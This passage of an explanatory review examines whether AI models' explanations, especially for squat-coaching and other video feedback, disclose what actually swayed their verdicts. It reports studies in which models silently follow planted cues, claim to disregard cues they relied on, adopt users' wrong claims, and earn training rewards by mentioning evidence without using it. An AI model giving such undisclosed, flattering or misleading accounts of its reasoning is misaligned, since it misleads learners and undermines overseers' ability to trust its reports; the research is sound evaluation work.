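|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61% | 70% | 88% |
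| MiMo-VL-7B | 70% | 59% | 85% |

These figures combine photographs, charts and maths problems. The improvement carried over to false statements that began with "Looking at the image", an opening that the training examples didn't include, and accuracy after true statements stayed above 93%. But the test questions came from the same three collections as the training questions, and the researchers had planted every error. The models may have learned to distrust an opening sentence in particular.

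For video, Zhu and colleagues tried remedies that need no training. When they instructed models to concentrate on the details or verify the answer, explicit corrections stayed at 9% or less. They then let the model pause, choose a stretch of the video and reload those frames, and they condensed any flawed reasoning into a corrected summary. With this procedure, two models explicitly corrected 19% to 31% of wrong objects. Without the reloaded frames, the rate fell to 0% to 4%, so seeing the frames again does seem to matter for video. Even with the full procedure, 51% to 70% of the reasoning chains built on the planted error.

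## Does the reasoning admit what swayed the model?

A learner can catch a false statement about a squat by replaying the clip, but an omission is harder to catch. If the caption "first week of training" determines the verdict and the model mentions only the knees, everything in the explanation may still be true. The learner can learn that the caption affected the verdict only if the explanation discloses it, which here means naming the caption as a reason for the verdict.

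To test disclosure, researchers usually plant the cue themselves. The tests below use written questions or still images, not clips of learners.

### Hints in written questions

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how the method developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hints into exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

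Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked instead whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. In the first test, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Larger models were less faithful on most tasks. But an answer can depend entirely on reasoning that omits the hint that steered it, so whether the reasoning discloses the hint must be tested separately.

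Newer models have higher reported rates of disclosure. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models the same six kinds of hints. Across all the answers that a text hint changed, the models acknowledged the hint 70% of the time, with a range from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but the two figures aren't really comparable because Young's hints were more explicit and the model version and judging differed.

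A rough keyword count found acknowledgments of what swayed the model in about 87% of the hidden chains of thought but only 29% of the visible answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A learner using an app that shows only the final answer would therefore miss most of these acknowledgments.

Disclosure also depends on how the cue reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user, such as whether the user was an expert or a novice. All 15 models were less likely to say they were tailoring the answer when the same text came from a tool, such as a profile lookup, than when it was in the user's message. They were also less likely to say so when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.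 A coaching app that looks up "advanced" in the learner's profile would be supplying the cue through a tool, which made disclosure less likely in this study.

### Two versions of one question

Balasubramanian and colleagues brought this kind of test to models that take images. They used 100 questions about which of two outlined objects in a picture is closer to the camera, and asked each one with a helpful and a misleading version of six cues:

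| Type of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker outline around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

The cue's influence on a model is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the cue helps − accuracy when the cue misleads.

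If a model gets 80 of the 100 questions right with a helpful cue and 60 with a misleading one, the gap is 20 percentage points. When a gap was statistically significant, the researchers selected the questions that the model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. Another model, GPT-4.1, then sorted the chains of thought into three groups. The example sentences about squats here are invented.

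| Group | What the chain of thought does | A squat equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Relied | Gives the cue as at least part of the reason | "This is a beginner, so the wobble is probably a fault." |
| Discarded | Mentions the cue but treats it as irrelevant | "The caption says beginner, but I'm judging only the movement." |
| Unmentioned | Leaves the cue out | "Your knees cave inward." |

Only "relied" counts as faithful. I think "discarded" is the worst of the three for a reader, because it gives an assurance that the cue didn't matter when the answer had followed it.

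The four models trained by reinforcement learning (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) had smaller accuracy gaps than the other eight, and their reasoning mentioned what had swayed their answers far more often. The reasoning of the other eight almost never did, however large the gap. Two of those eight had been fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning, so learning to write out reasoning was not enough to produce disclosure.

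Even the four better models disclosed visual cues less often than textual ones, and they almost never disclosed the effect of a thicker outline or an object's position. They also disclosed cues less often when the cue pointed to the right answer. This is a problem for a learner whose knees do cave inward, because a model that reaches the correct verdict for the wrong reason is especially likely not to disclose that reason.

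Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models disclose a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable. They found some support for this in two existing image collections, where the misleading cue is part of the picture and not a hint or mark added to the question. In one, models sorted birds into water birds and land birds, and the background could mislead them. In the other, models decided whether a celebrity was blond, and gender could mislead them because blond hair is more common among women in those photographs. Models named the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of cases, but gender in at most 1%, although many mentioned the person's gender.

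The models whose reasoning disclosed almost none of the six added cues often disclosed the background. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so 88% of the time, as often as QVQ. Reinforcement learning may therefore make less difference to disclosure when the cue seems like a legitimate reason for the answer.

The comparison between birds and celebrities is uneven. Gender changed accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, while the background changed it by up to 64. The researchers also had no photographs of the same person as a man and as a woman, so they couldn't tell which individual answers gender had changed. Still, if the pattern holds for coaching, a model's explanations might readily mention dim lighting but not a learner's weight.

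### When the steps and the answer disagree

In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this "inconsistent" reasoning, in which the steps support one answer but the model gives another. Such reasoning was more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer.

Such a contradiction could be a warning sign, because a reader can notice it without knowing what the cue was. If a coach's reply describes the knees, depth and back as good but ends with "fault", something other than those observations probably influenced the verdict. A developer could flag such replies automatically.

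The program would miss many cases because inconsistent reasoning was less common with visual cues, which models disclose least, and was rare in the bird and celebrity photographs.

It would also miss cases where the cue changes the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about still images, including clocks, tissue samples and maths figures. They kept the questions each model got right and asked them again with a user's wrong claim added. When the user simply stated the wrong answer, GPT-5.4 Mini adopted it 79% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 31%.

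The claim swayed the reasoning about as often as the answers. Across five phrasings of the claim, Gemini's rates were 17.9% for reasoning and 17.0% for answers. When Islam and colleagues restored a model's own earlier reasoning on the maths problems, 79% of the swayed answers became correct again, so the altered reasoning had caused most of those errors. A learner who writes "my knees stayed out" may therefore get an explanation that consistently supports the claim, even if it is false.

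### Disclosing a cue and following it anyway

A model can disclose more about what swayed it while judging worse. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (*Beyond What They Say*, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon in 50 scenes that it had judged correctly without a cue. They then marked the image to endorse a wrong answer, and in another run added a text hint endorsing the same answer.

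| Misleading cues | Gave the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and a text hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

A developer who tracked only silent errors would think the model had improved, even though it was now wrong almost every time. The explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49 that accompanied the wrong answer in the second run, 35 mentioned only the text hint and eight mentioned the marks. Similarly, a squat-coaching model's explanation may seem candid because it mentions the influence of the word "advanced", yet omit the influence of the club logo on the learner's shirt.

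Asking for disclosure didn't reliably help. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told models to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, the models followed misleading cues more often in seven of 12 comparisons and less often in three.

They also ran small tests on newer commercial models, with very mixed results. GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed no misleading cues on 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they show that silent errors still occur.

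### A hypothetical test with squats

Nobody appears to have published a test that changes one detail in a coaching video and checks whether the model's reasoning discloses that detail's effect on its feedback. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) introduced a test of whether video models side with a user's misleading statement, but it uses general videos. Rewording a guideline can shift models' verdicts on sports clips. Monte e Freitas and colleagues found one chain of thought about a sports clip that read, "Considering the Olympics, the execution is likely high." The model gave the setting as a reason, but we can't tell whether the setting raised the score without comparing a version of the clip with a different setting.

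Suppose a researcher has 200 squat clips, half of which trainers judged faulty. The model judges each clip twice, once with a prompt that calls the learner "beginner" and once with a prompt that says "advanced". If "advanced" pushes verdicts towards "correct form", it makes them more accurate for the good squats and less accurate for the faulty ones, and "beginner" does the reverse.

Say the model judges 40 squats correctly only with the helpful label and 10 correctly only with the misleading one. The accuracy gap is (40 − 10) / 200, or 15 percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, Balasubramanian and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of flip:

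χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*) = (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18.

This is far above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. The researcher then checks whether each of the 40 explanations that came with the misleading label names the label as a reason. If 12 do, the disclosure rate is 12 / 40, or 30%.

That figure is probably too low. Ten verdicts flipped against the label, so roughly ten of the 40 that flipped toward it may also have done so by chance, and in those cases the model had no influence to disclose. Among verdicts that the label did sway, the rate would be closer to 12 / 30, or 40%. This correction matters more for coaching than for easier tasks, because a model that judges form only slightly better than chance may often flip by chance. Running each clip twice with the same label would show how often this happens.

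To test a club logo, the researcher should edit it into the footage, since no one performs exactly the same squat twice. Body type is harder to test. The researcher could animate two different bodies with the same recorded movement, but limb proportions affect what a good squat looks like, so a different verdict might be justified. A stricter standard for advanced learners may also be justified, but the model should tell the learner about it. Based on the still-image results, I expect models to disclose the label more often than the logo, and body type least often.

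### How much an omission proves

Disclosure rates depend heavily on who or what classifies the chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 chains of thought and got overall rates of 74%, 83% and 70%. For hints attributed to a professor, two of the methods gave 97% and 54%, mainly because they differed in whether they counted a mention of the professor as a reason for the answer. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another.

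The finding that models often leave out visual cues is probably more reliable than the split between "relied" and "discarded", because it is easier to detect a mention of a cue than to decide what the mention meant. In Rahimiakbar and colleagues' sample, the model judge matched the final human labels in 112 of 113 judgements about whether an explanation mentioned a cue. Even this finding is less certain for closed models that show only summaries of their reasoning.

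Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation isn't unfaithful just because it omits a hint. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer, so the explanation may only be incomplete. They had small models answer the same written question many times. Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint in at least one of 16 attempts. For hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. They also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer partly through the written reasoning, in which case the reasoning still reflects some of how the model reached its answer.

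This is a good argument against dismissing chains of thought as worthless. But a learner usually reads one explanation, not 16. If that explanation omits the caption that decided the verdict, the learner misses what they most needed to know.

Planted cues may also be a poor guide to natural ones. In *Human Visual Explanations Mitigate Bias in AI-Based Assessment of Surgeon Skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied a system that rates suturing from surgical video and writes no text. At a Houston hospital, its "low skill" ratings for needle driving were right about 57% of the time for less experienced surgeons and 80% for more experienced ones. At the University of Southern California, the pattern was reversed, at 85% and 75%. Retraining the system on equal numbers of clips from both groups didn't remove the bias, so the researchers doubt that it was responding to signs of experience.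 Unless researchers know which feature of the clips is responsible, they can't plant it in a test or check whether an explanation mentions it.

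## How is the quality of an explanation scored, and do the scores detect unfaithfulness?

Suppose two AI coaches watch the same squat and both write "Fault: your knees cave inward." One based its verdict on the knees, and the other on the caption "first week of training". A score that depends only on the text, the clip and a human coach's comment will be the same for both, so it can't detect that the second explanation is unfaithful.

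Most published scores for explanations are of this kind. They can still measure, with varying success, whether an explanation is grounded, plausible or close to what a coach would say. The evidence below on word overlap and human preference comes from sports and fitness clips, while the evidence on checking individual steps comes from general videos and still images.

### Counting shared words

The simplest method is to count the words that a comment shares with a reference, usually a coach's comment on the same clip. If the reference is "your knees cave inward as you stand up" and the model generates "your knees cave outward as you stand up", seven of the eight words match even though the two comments describe opposite movements.

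BLEU-4, a score that comes from research on machine translation, takes the share of the model's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. Here those shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. The score is the fourth root of their product:

(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = (1/16)^(1/4) = 0.5, or 50 out of 100.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The table compares the false comment with a correct one that uses different words.

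| Model's comment | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Your knees cave outward as you stand up" | 50 | 88 |
| "Both knees collapse toward each other on the way up" | 0 | 22 |

A model that wrote "slightly" in place of "inward" would also get 50 and 88, because these scores count an opposite the same as any other mismatch. METEOR gives credit for synonyms and related word forms, which raises the second comment's score a little. CIDEr weights rare words more heavily than common ones, so "inward" would probably count for more than "you", but it doesn't specifically penalise contradictions either.

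BERTScore compares words by how a language model represents their meaning, not by their spelling. That should reward paraphrases, but it gave similar scores to all six systems that Ashutosh and Grauman compared on fitness videos. Their BERTScores ranged from 86.0 to 87.8, while their ROUGE-L scores ranged from 7.1 to 18.1. A language model is also likely to represent "inward" and "outward" similarly, because they occur in similar sentences.

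### The case for word overlap

Ashutosh and Grauman accept that several different comments may suit one clip, but they defend these scores by arguing that the scores correlate strongly with people's ratings of feedback. As evidence, they cite *ExpertAF* (Ashutosh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier model that comments on basketball, soccer and climbing clips. For each sport, five people who knew its basics and had not worked on the project rated comments from several systems on a scale from 1 to 4. ExpertAF's comments received the highest ratings from these people and the highest BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores.

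This is a fair reason to use word overlap for comparing systems. Over the test set's 1,272 examples, chance matches and mismatches in wording should largely average out, and a system that detects more of what coaches notice will tend to use more of their words. But a learner reads one comment about one attempt, and agreement on which system is best is little evidence of whether that comment is true.

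Writing in a coach's style also raises the average scores. On BLEU-4, the system that copies the comment from the most similar training video scored 42.1, compared with 28.5 for an untrained general model and 44.9 for ExpertAF. A language model had condensed every reference into a single sentence, and any system trained on such sentences can learn to imitate their style.

In one example, the reference describes a climber as exhausted and struggling, with poor hand and arm positioning. ExpertAF generated feedback that the climber was struggling to hold the position and couldn't make the next move. Both mention the struggle, but ExpertAF left out the hand and arm positioning, the only problem in the reference that the climber could have corrected.

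A reference can be incomplete too. Ashutosh and colleagues point out that a coach may mention only one fault in a basketball shot when both the hand placement and the jump are wrong. A model that correctly names the other fault then loses points. Researchers still use the ExpertAF comments despite these problems. Ding and colleagues included them in the training and test data for X-AQA in November 2026.

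A high score is even weaker evidence of faithfulness when a model wrote the references. Qi and colleagues report that their Explainable Fitness Assessor improved CIDEr by 16.0% and accuracy in judging form by 2.1% over earlier methods. A video model wrote the reference explanations to justify verdicts it had been given, and experts checked them. The 16.0% gain therefore shows only that the Assessor's explanations resemble those references more closely than earlier methods' did, not that they reflect what its own verdicts depended on.

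### Can a model judge see the fault?

A model judge, a language model that grades another model's text, can easily distinguish "inward" from "outward". Developers can ask it to rate an explanation for factuality, logic and helpfulness. It can rate logic and guess at helpfulness from the text alone. To rate factuality, it needs either a reliable description of the attempt or the ability to see what happened in the clip.

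Many judges get a description, usually a coach's comment. In the *FormCoach* tests, GPT-4.1 graded corrections this way, including its own.

A judge that uses the clip doesn't depend on what a coach happened to mention, but it has the same weaknesses in processing video as the models it grades. A judge that detects only 20% of faulty squats, like the model in the earlier example, would approve the false sentence "your knees stay over your toes" for four out of five squats where the knees cave inward. The judge and the model it grades may also have the same biases about how a squat looks, in which case the judge will tend to confirm the model's mistakes.

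In *ViRectify*, Hei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find errors in reasoning about general videos. They collected more than 30,000 flawed solutions, some with errors inserted by GPT-4o and others with mistakes that smaller models had made on their own. The tested model had to mark each step as right or wrong, cite the relevant stretch of video and write a correction that led to the right answer.

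GPT-5 correctly judged 78% of the steps as right or wrong. If its errors were independent, it would judge every step of a five-step explanation correctly only 29% of the time (0.78^5). Its corrections led to the right answer in 32% of cases. The 78% may overstate its ability, because the average solution contains almost five wrong steps, and a judge that tends to call steps wrong would score well on these solutions. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

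OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the answer key from captions of the videos, and experts checked a subset. If a caption missed a brief movement, a judge that detected the movement could lose points for it.

Hei and colleagues also had models correct one another. GPT-4o reached the right answer for 33% of the flawed solutions from the small model InternVL3-8B, while InternVL3-8B did so for only 14% of GPT-4o's. Smaller models were especially bad at recognising their own mistakes. A developer who wants to check a coach's feedback should therefore use a different model to judge it, particularly if the coach is a small model.

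Another experiment tested whether a written correction helps its reader. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, received a rationale without the final answer and tried the question again. It got 66% of the answers right with rationales from the answer key, but no more than 16% with rationales written by other models. Most model-written rationales were therefore of little use to this model, though a human learner might get more or less out of them.

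### Checking one sentence at a time

A single rating for a whole explanation can hide one false sentence among several true ones. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each sentence of a model's reasoning about a still image.

The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image. It then labels each sentence as perception if it describes the image, or as reasoning if it draws a conclusion. For a squat, "your knees cave inward" would be perception and "so this squat needs work" would be reasoning. Finally, the judge checks every perception sentence against the image. The score is

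ungrounded rate = ungrounded perception sentences / all perception sentences.

Uppaal and colleagues call a sentence that passes their test "visually faithful", but they measure only whether it is grounded. Their score can't detect when a model reaches its answer by a shortcut and writes the reasoning afterwards to justify it, a possibility they acknowledge.

To validate the judge, two of the researchers annotated 300 chains of thought by hand. Their agreement with the judge was 0.93 for the number of perception sentences and 0.69 for the number of ungrounded ones, where 1 is perfect. On one set of science questions, agreement on the number of ungrounded sentences was only 0.56. These figures compare counts per chain, so if the judge and a person each marked one ungrounded sentence, they would agree fully even if they marked different sentences. Asking the judge to justify its labels slightly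 lowered agreement on the ungrounded count, from 0.69 to 0.65.

A model can be more accurate than another and still have a higher ungrounded rate. The table shows results for four open-weight models with 7 billion parameters on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details.

| Model | Ungrounded rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
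| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |

The most accurate of the four models also had the most ungrounded sentences, and the least accurate had the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who chose a coach by its answer accuracy could end up with the one whose descriptions are least reliable. Uppaal and colleagues also show chains where the model misdescribes the image and still answers correctly, and one where it describes the image accurately but draws the wrong conclusion.

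The same kind of check can also repair the reasoning. A second model flags the first ungrounded sentence, the original model rewrites it, and the reasoning continues from there. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the second model, ThinkLite-VL's ungrounded rate on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. Some of the drop in the ungrounded rate may only reflect agreement between two Claude models, because one flagged the sentences and the other graded the result.

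With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the ungrounded rate also fell, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. In 40% of 5,532 attempted repairs, the model failed to produce an acceptable rewritten sentence in three tries.

### Matching the steps of an answer key

*VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a video model's reasoning with a written answer key that lists the steps leading to each answer. Gemini 2.0 drafted these steps, and people checked them. The benchmark has 1,034 questions about 859 general videos.

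GPT-4o splits the model's reasoning into steps and compares them with the key. It calculates recall, the share of the key's steps that the model also wrote, and precision, the share of the model's steps that are right. The final score combines the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Steps that GPT-4o can't confirm or refute from the key don't count towards precision. This would be a serious gap for coaching. If the key covers only the knees, a model could also invent a heel lift without being penalised.

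The score also depends on how much a model writes. On the perception part of the test, LLaVA-Video-7B had 96% precision but only 11% recall, because it usually wrote only one or two steps. Its overall reasoning score was lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's (27% against 38%), although it answered slightly more questions correctly (32.5% against 30.4%).

Reasoning scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 across all the models, which Qi, Zhao and colleagues take as confirmation that good reasoning is critical for good answers. But a larger and better-trained model will tend to write better steps and give better answers even if the answers don't depend on the steps. Testing whether they do requires editing the steps, as in the planted-error experiments.

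In one of their examples, a video contains two news anchors, a man at the start and a woman at about 2:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly answered "two", but its explanation missed the woman and counted a man in a warehouse as an anchor. The step score catches both errors, which an accuracy score would have missed. The explanation may still be faithful, though, because the model may have arrived at two by counting the wrong man. So a step score, high or low, doesn't prove whether an explanation is faithful.

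### Asking people which feedback they prefer

People can judge qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether advice is clear. Lee, Saiki and colleagues (2026), in *ViSTAR*, asked 16 basketball players to rank three pieces of feedback on each of five recorded moves. One came from a coach, and GPT-4 wrote the other two from measurements of the player's joints. For one of those two, a filter first selected the most important differences from an expert's movement. GPT-4 didn't watch the video, so the study tested generated feedback, not a video model.

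The players watched the expert's move and the recorded attempt, and didn't know who or what had written the feedback. Of the 80 first-place rankings, 33 (41%) went to the filtered version, 24 (30%) to the unfiltered version and 23 (29%) to the coach's feedback.

Much of the filtered version's lead comes from the crossover dribble, where it won 10 of 16 first places and the coach won 3. On the other four moves combined, the three were nearly tied, with 23 first places for the filtered version, 21 for the unfiltered version and 20 for the coach. The counts of lower places contain an error, since the coach's places add up to 71 and the unfiltered version's to 89, when both should be 80. The first-place counts do match the results for each move.

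Lee and colleagues asked the players to consider whether feedback was clear, helped to identify the error and could be acted on, but not whether it was correct. The generated advice was more specific than the coach's. For instance, it mentioned shifting weight to the right foot, where a coach might say to focus on timing. Specific advice seems easier to act on whether or not it is correct.

The players also couldn't tell how well the feedback reflected the measurements behind it. GPT-4's instructions include a sample input about excessive movement of the left knee and left elbow. The sample reply warns about losing balance and suggests adjusting the right leg, which isn't in the input, and it omits the elbow. GPT-4 was also told to ignore the spine and torso unless nothing else was wrong, so a player with a poorly positioned back could get clear, actionable feedback that didn't mention the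 back, and rank it first.

In the second part of the study, one player said that he could trust the feedback when it matched his own judgement, and a few others were confused when it didn't. Trust of this kind depends on whether the feedback seems plausible, so a learner who wrongly believes that his knees stayed out would trust feedback that agreed with him.

Lee and colleagues also measured the players' movements. With the full system, their joints deviated from the expert's by 10.8 degrees on the first attempt, compared with 15.0 degrees when they reviewed their own recordings. This is better evidence of usefulness than a vote. However, the system also showed players a 3D avatar and marked misplaced joints in red, so the written feedback may not have caused the difference.

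One way to score an explanation is to ask people whether it is correct. In a small test on clips from YouTube tutorials, Ashutosh and Grauman had three people judge each piece of CrossTrainer's feedback. For 75% of the pieces, the majority judged the feedback actionable and correct. The tutors in these clips were demonstrating mistakes on purpose, which may make the mistakes easier to see than those in a learner's own attempt.

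Researchers have also compared systems' explanations with experts' own. In 2023, Kiyasseh and colleagues tested an AI system that highlights the video frames most relevant to its rating of a surgeon. The highlighted frames often matched the ones experts chose, but the match was better for some groups of surgeons than for others, and differed, for example, between novices and experts. Explanations can therefore be good on average but worse for the people who most need them. Even if the system highlighted exactly the frames an expert would, its rating could still depend on something else.

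### What each method can detect

A judge who reads only the explanation can detect unfaithfulness if the explanation contradicts its own verdict. Otherwise, detecting it requires an experiment on the model that produced the verdict, such as the masking test used to measure the cite gap. The last row of the table covers usefulness, which requires measuring what learners do next.

| Method | Grounded? | Faithful? | Plausible? | Useful? |
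|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference | Weak evidence | No | Weak evidence | No |
| Model judge with a reference | Only for what the reference covers | Only obvious contradictions | Partly | No |
| Model judge with the clip | Yes, if the judge can see the fault | Only obvious contradictions | Partly | No |
| Sentence-by-sentence check against the image | Yes, within the judge's limits | No | No | No |
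| Matching steps to an answer key | Only for what the key covers | No | No | No |
| Preference vote | Only if raters check the clip | No | Yes | Only whether it seems useful |
| Agreement with experts' explanations | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Masking the cited evidence | No | Yes, for dependence on that evidence | No | No |
| Editing the written reasoning | No | Yes, for dependence on that reasoning | No | No |
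| Planting a cue and checking for disclosure | No | Yes, for that cue | No | No |
| Measuring learners' later attempts | No | No | No | Yes |

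## Can training make explanations follow the evidence?

A training reward based only on an explanation's text has the same weakness as any other text-based score, and the model learns to write whatever raises the reward. Several teams have added a reward for the reasoning to the usual rewards for the answer and format, and most report higher accuracy.

Training can make a model more accurate without making its explanations more faithful. Shu and colleagues found that most models trained to cite a moment in a video became more accurate but depended less on the moment they cited. The studies below used general videos, computer-generated scenes or still images, and none tested its method on clips of learners.

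### A bonus for mentioning the evidence

Luo and colleagues designed the Visual Evidence Reward to counter the drift they had found in video models' reasoning. It works like this:

1. Before training, a large video model receives each video with its question and the correct answer, and describes the visual details that support that answer.
2. During training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes eight responses to each question, each with reasoning and an answer.
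3. A model judge compares the reasoning in each response with the description. It outputs 1 if the reasoning uses facts from the description and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A correct response with a 1 earns a bonus of 0.3. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however good its reasoning.
5. Training makes responses that score above their group's average more probable and the others less probable.

If *r* is the ordinary reward for correctness, format and length, the rule is

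reward = *r* + 0.3 if the answer is correct and the judge outputs 1; otherwise reward = *r*.

The strength of each push is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If three of eight responses are correct and mention the evidence, three are correct but don't mention it, and two are wrong, their advantages are 0.85, 0.27 and −1.68 respectively. Here, correctness affects the advantage more than mentioning the evidence does. If all eight are correct and half mention the evidence, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. So on easy questions, where every response is correct, the bonus alone determines which reasoning the model learns.

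Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.0 percentage points over ten sets of video questions, and 9.0 points on VideoHallucer, which tests for invented details. They measure these gains against the starting model when it reasons before answering, and that reasoning usually lowered its accuracy. Compared with the starting model's direct answers, the average gain is only about 1.7 points, and the gain is below one point on six of the ten sets.

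### Mentioning evidence or using it?

The judge in this method compares two texts without access to the video, so reasoning can get the bonus by repeating a mistake in the description. Such a mistake can also deny the bonus to accurate reasoning. Luo and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the response loses only its bonus, but when all eight answers are correct, a response without the bonus gets a negative advantage.

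The descriptions may well contain mistakes, because the model already has the answer when it writes them. In one published example, the question is which object a person will take next. The "evidence" is that the person removes both shoes and that "the next step would be to put them away". The second part is a prediction, not something the video shows.

Luo and colleagues also tried replacing these descriptions with general captions written without the question. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points on nine sets and rose by 0.3 on the tenth, so the content of the description made little difference to accuracy.

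Even if the description were perfect, the reward wouldn't test faithfulness, because the model gets the bonus for mentioning the evidence and the judge can't check whether the model used it.

### Evidence that is enough on its own

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (October 2025) tests whether models use the evidence they select. It studies models that zoom in on still images to answer questions. The model writes some text, requests a crop of the image, receives it and continues. Its chain of reasoning contains both text and images, and the researchers changed one while keeping the other fixed.

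To change the text, the researchers had GPT-4o replace one fact with a wrong one taken from the answer options. To change the visual part, they replaced the crop with one from elsewhere in the image that barely overlapped it. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on two sets of questions about small details in large images. The last row gives results for a model trained with their own method, SCCM (Sufficient-Component Cause Model learning).

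| Model | V* Bench: false text | V* Bench: wrong crop | HR-Bench 8K: false text | HR-Bench 8K: wrong crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| SCCM | −17.8 | −3.7 | −16.9 | −1.7 |

Giving the two existing models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, a wrong crop produced no statistically significant changes. They zoomed in on part of the image but then made little use of the crop they received.

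The comparison with text is somewhat unfair, though, because the false text gives a wrong answer, while a wrong crop usually just fails to show the object. The full image also stays in the input, so the model can still find the object there.

The researchers blame the reward used to train the existing models, which encouraged zooming in but didn't check whether the crop was any use. Their replacement is

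reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × *s* × *m*.

Here *s* is 1 if another model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor *m* is the average amount of image data in the group's crops divided by the amount in this response's crops, capped at 2. If its crops are sufficient, a response with the average amount of image data earns 0.5, and a response with half that amount earns 1.

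To see which parts of the reward mattered, the researchers trained four versions from the same starting model:

| What the reward covers, besides accuracy and format | Crops sufficient for the right answer (V* Bench) | Total area cropped, as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% | 15% |
| Zooming in | 7.9% | 8% |
| Sufficient crops | 58.1% | 199% |
| Sufficient and small crops | 75.9% | 4% |

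Rewarding the model for zooming in produced worse evidence than giving no extra reward. Rewarding sufficiency alone taught it to crop twice, keeping the entire image each time. Only the full reward produced small crops that usually contained the answer. Human judges found 72% of SCCM's crops sufficient, compared with 44% of Pixel-Reasoner's, so the improvement doesn't depend on the model judge.

The evidence that the model also relies more on its crops is weaker. A wrong crop lowered SCCM's accuracy on V* Bench by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner. SCCM's drop was statistically significant, but its average drops on the two HR-Bench sets were not. False text had a larger effect than a wrong crop, about five times as large on V* Bench for both models. SCCM's answers seem to depend more on the whole chain, but the relative influence of text and picture hasn't changed.

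With squats, the model that checks sufficiency would have to recognise a knee fault from the cropped frames, and video models are poor at this. The preference for small crops would also discourage citing every frame, even though praise such as "your knees stay over your toes throughout" requires that evidence.

### Separate rewards for looking and reasoning

When a single reward covers the whole response, a good observation followed by a bad inference counts as a failure. In *VIDEOP2R*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model to write its observations first, then its reasoning and answer. They rewarded these two parts separately, so each reward affects only the tokens in its own part.

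The reasoning reward depends mainly on whether the answer is correct. For the observation reward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is given the question and the correct answer, and judges whether the observation is enough to support that answer. A good observation can earn credit even when the final answer is wrong, which isn't possible with the Visual Evidence Reward. The trained model achieved the best results on six of seven sets of video questions, with gains of 1.9 to 9.1 points over the model it started from.

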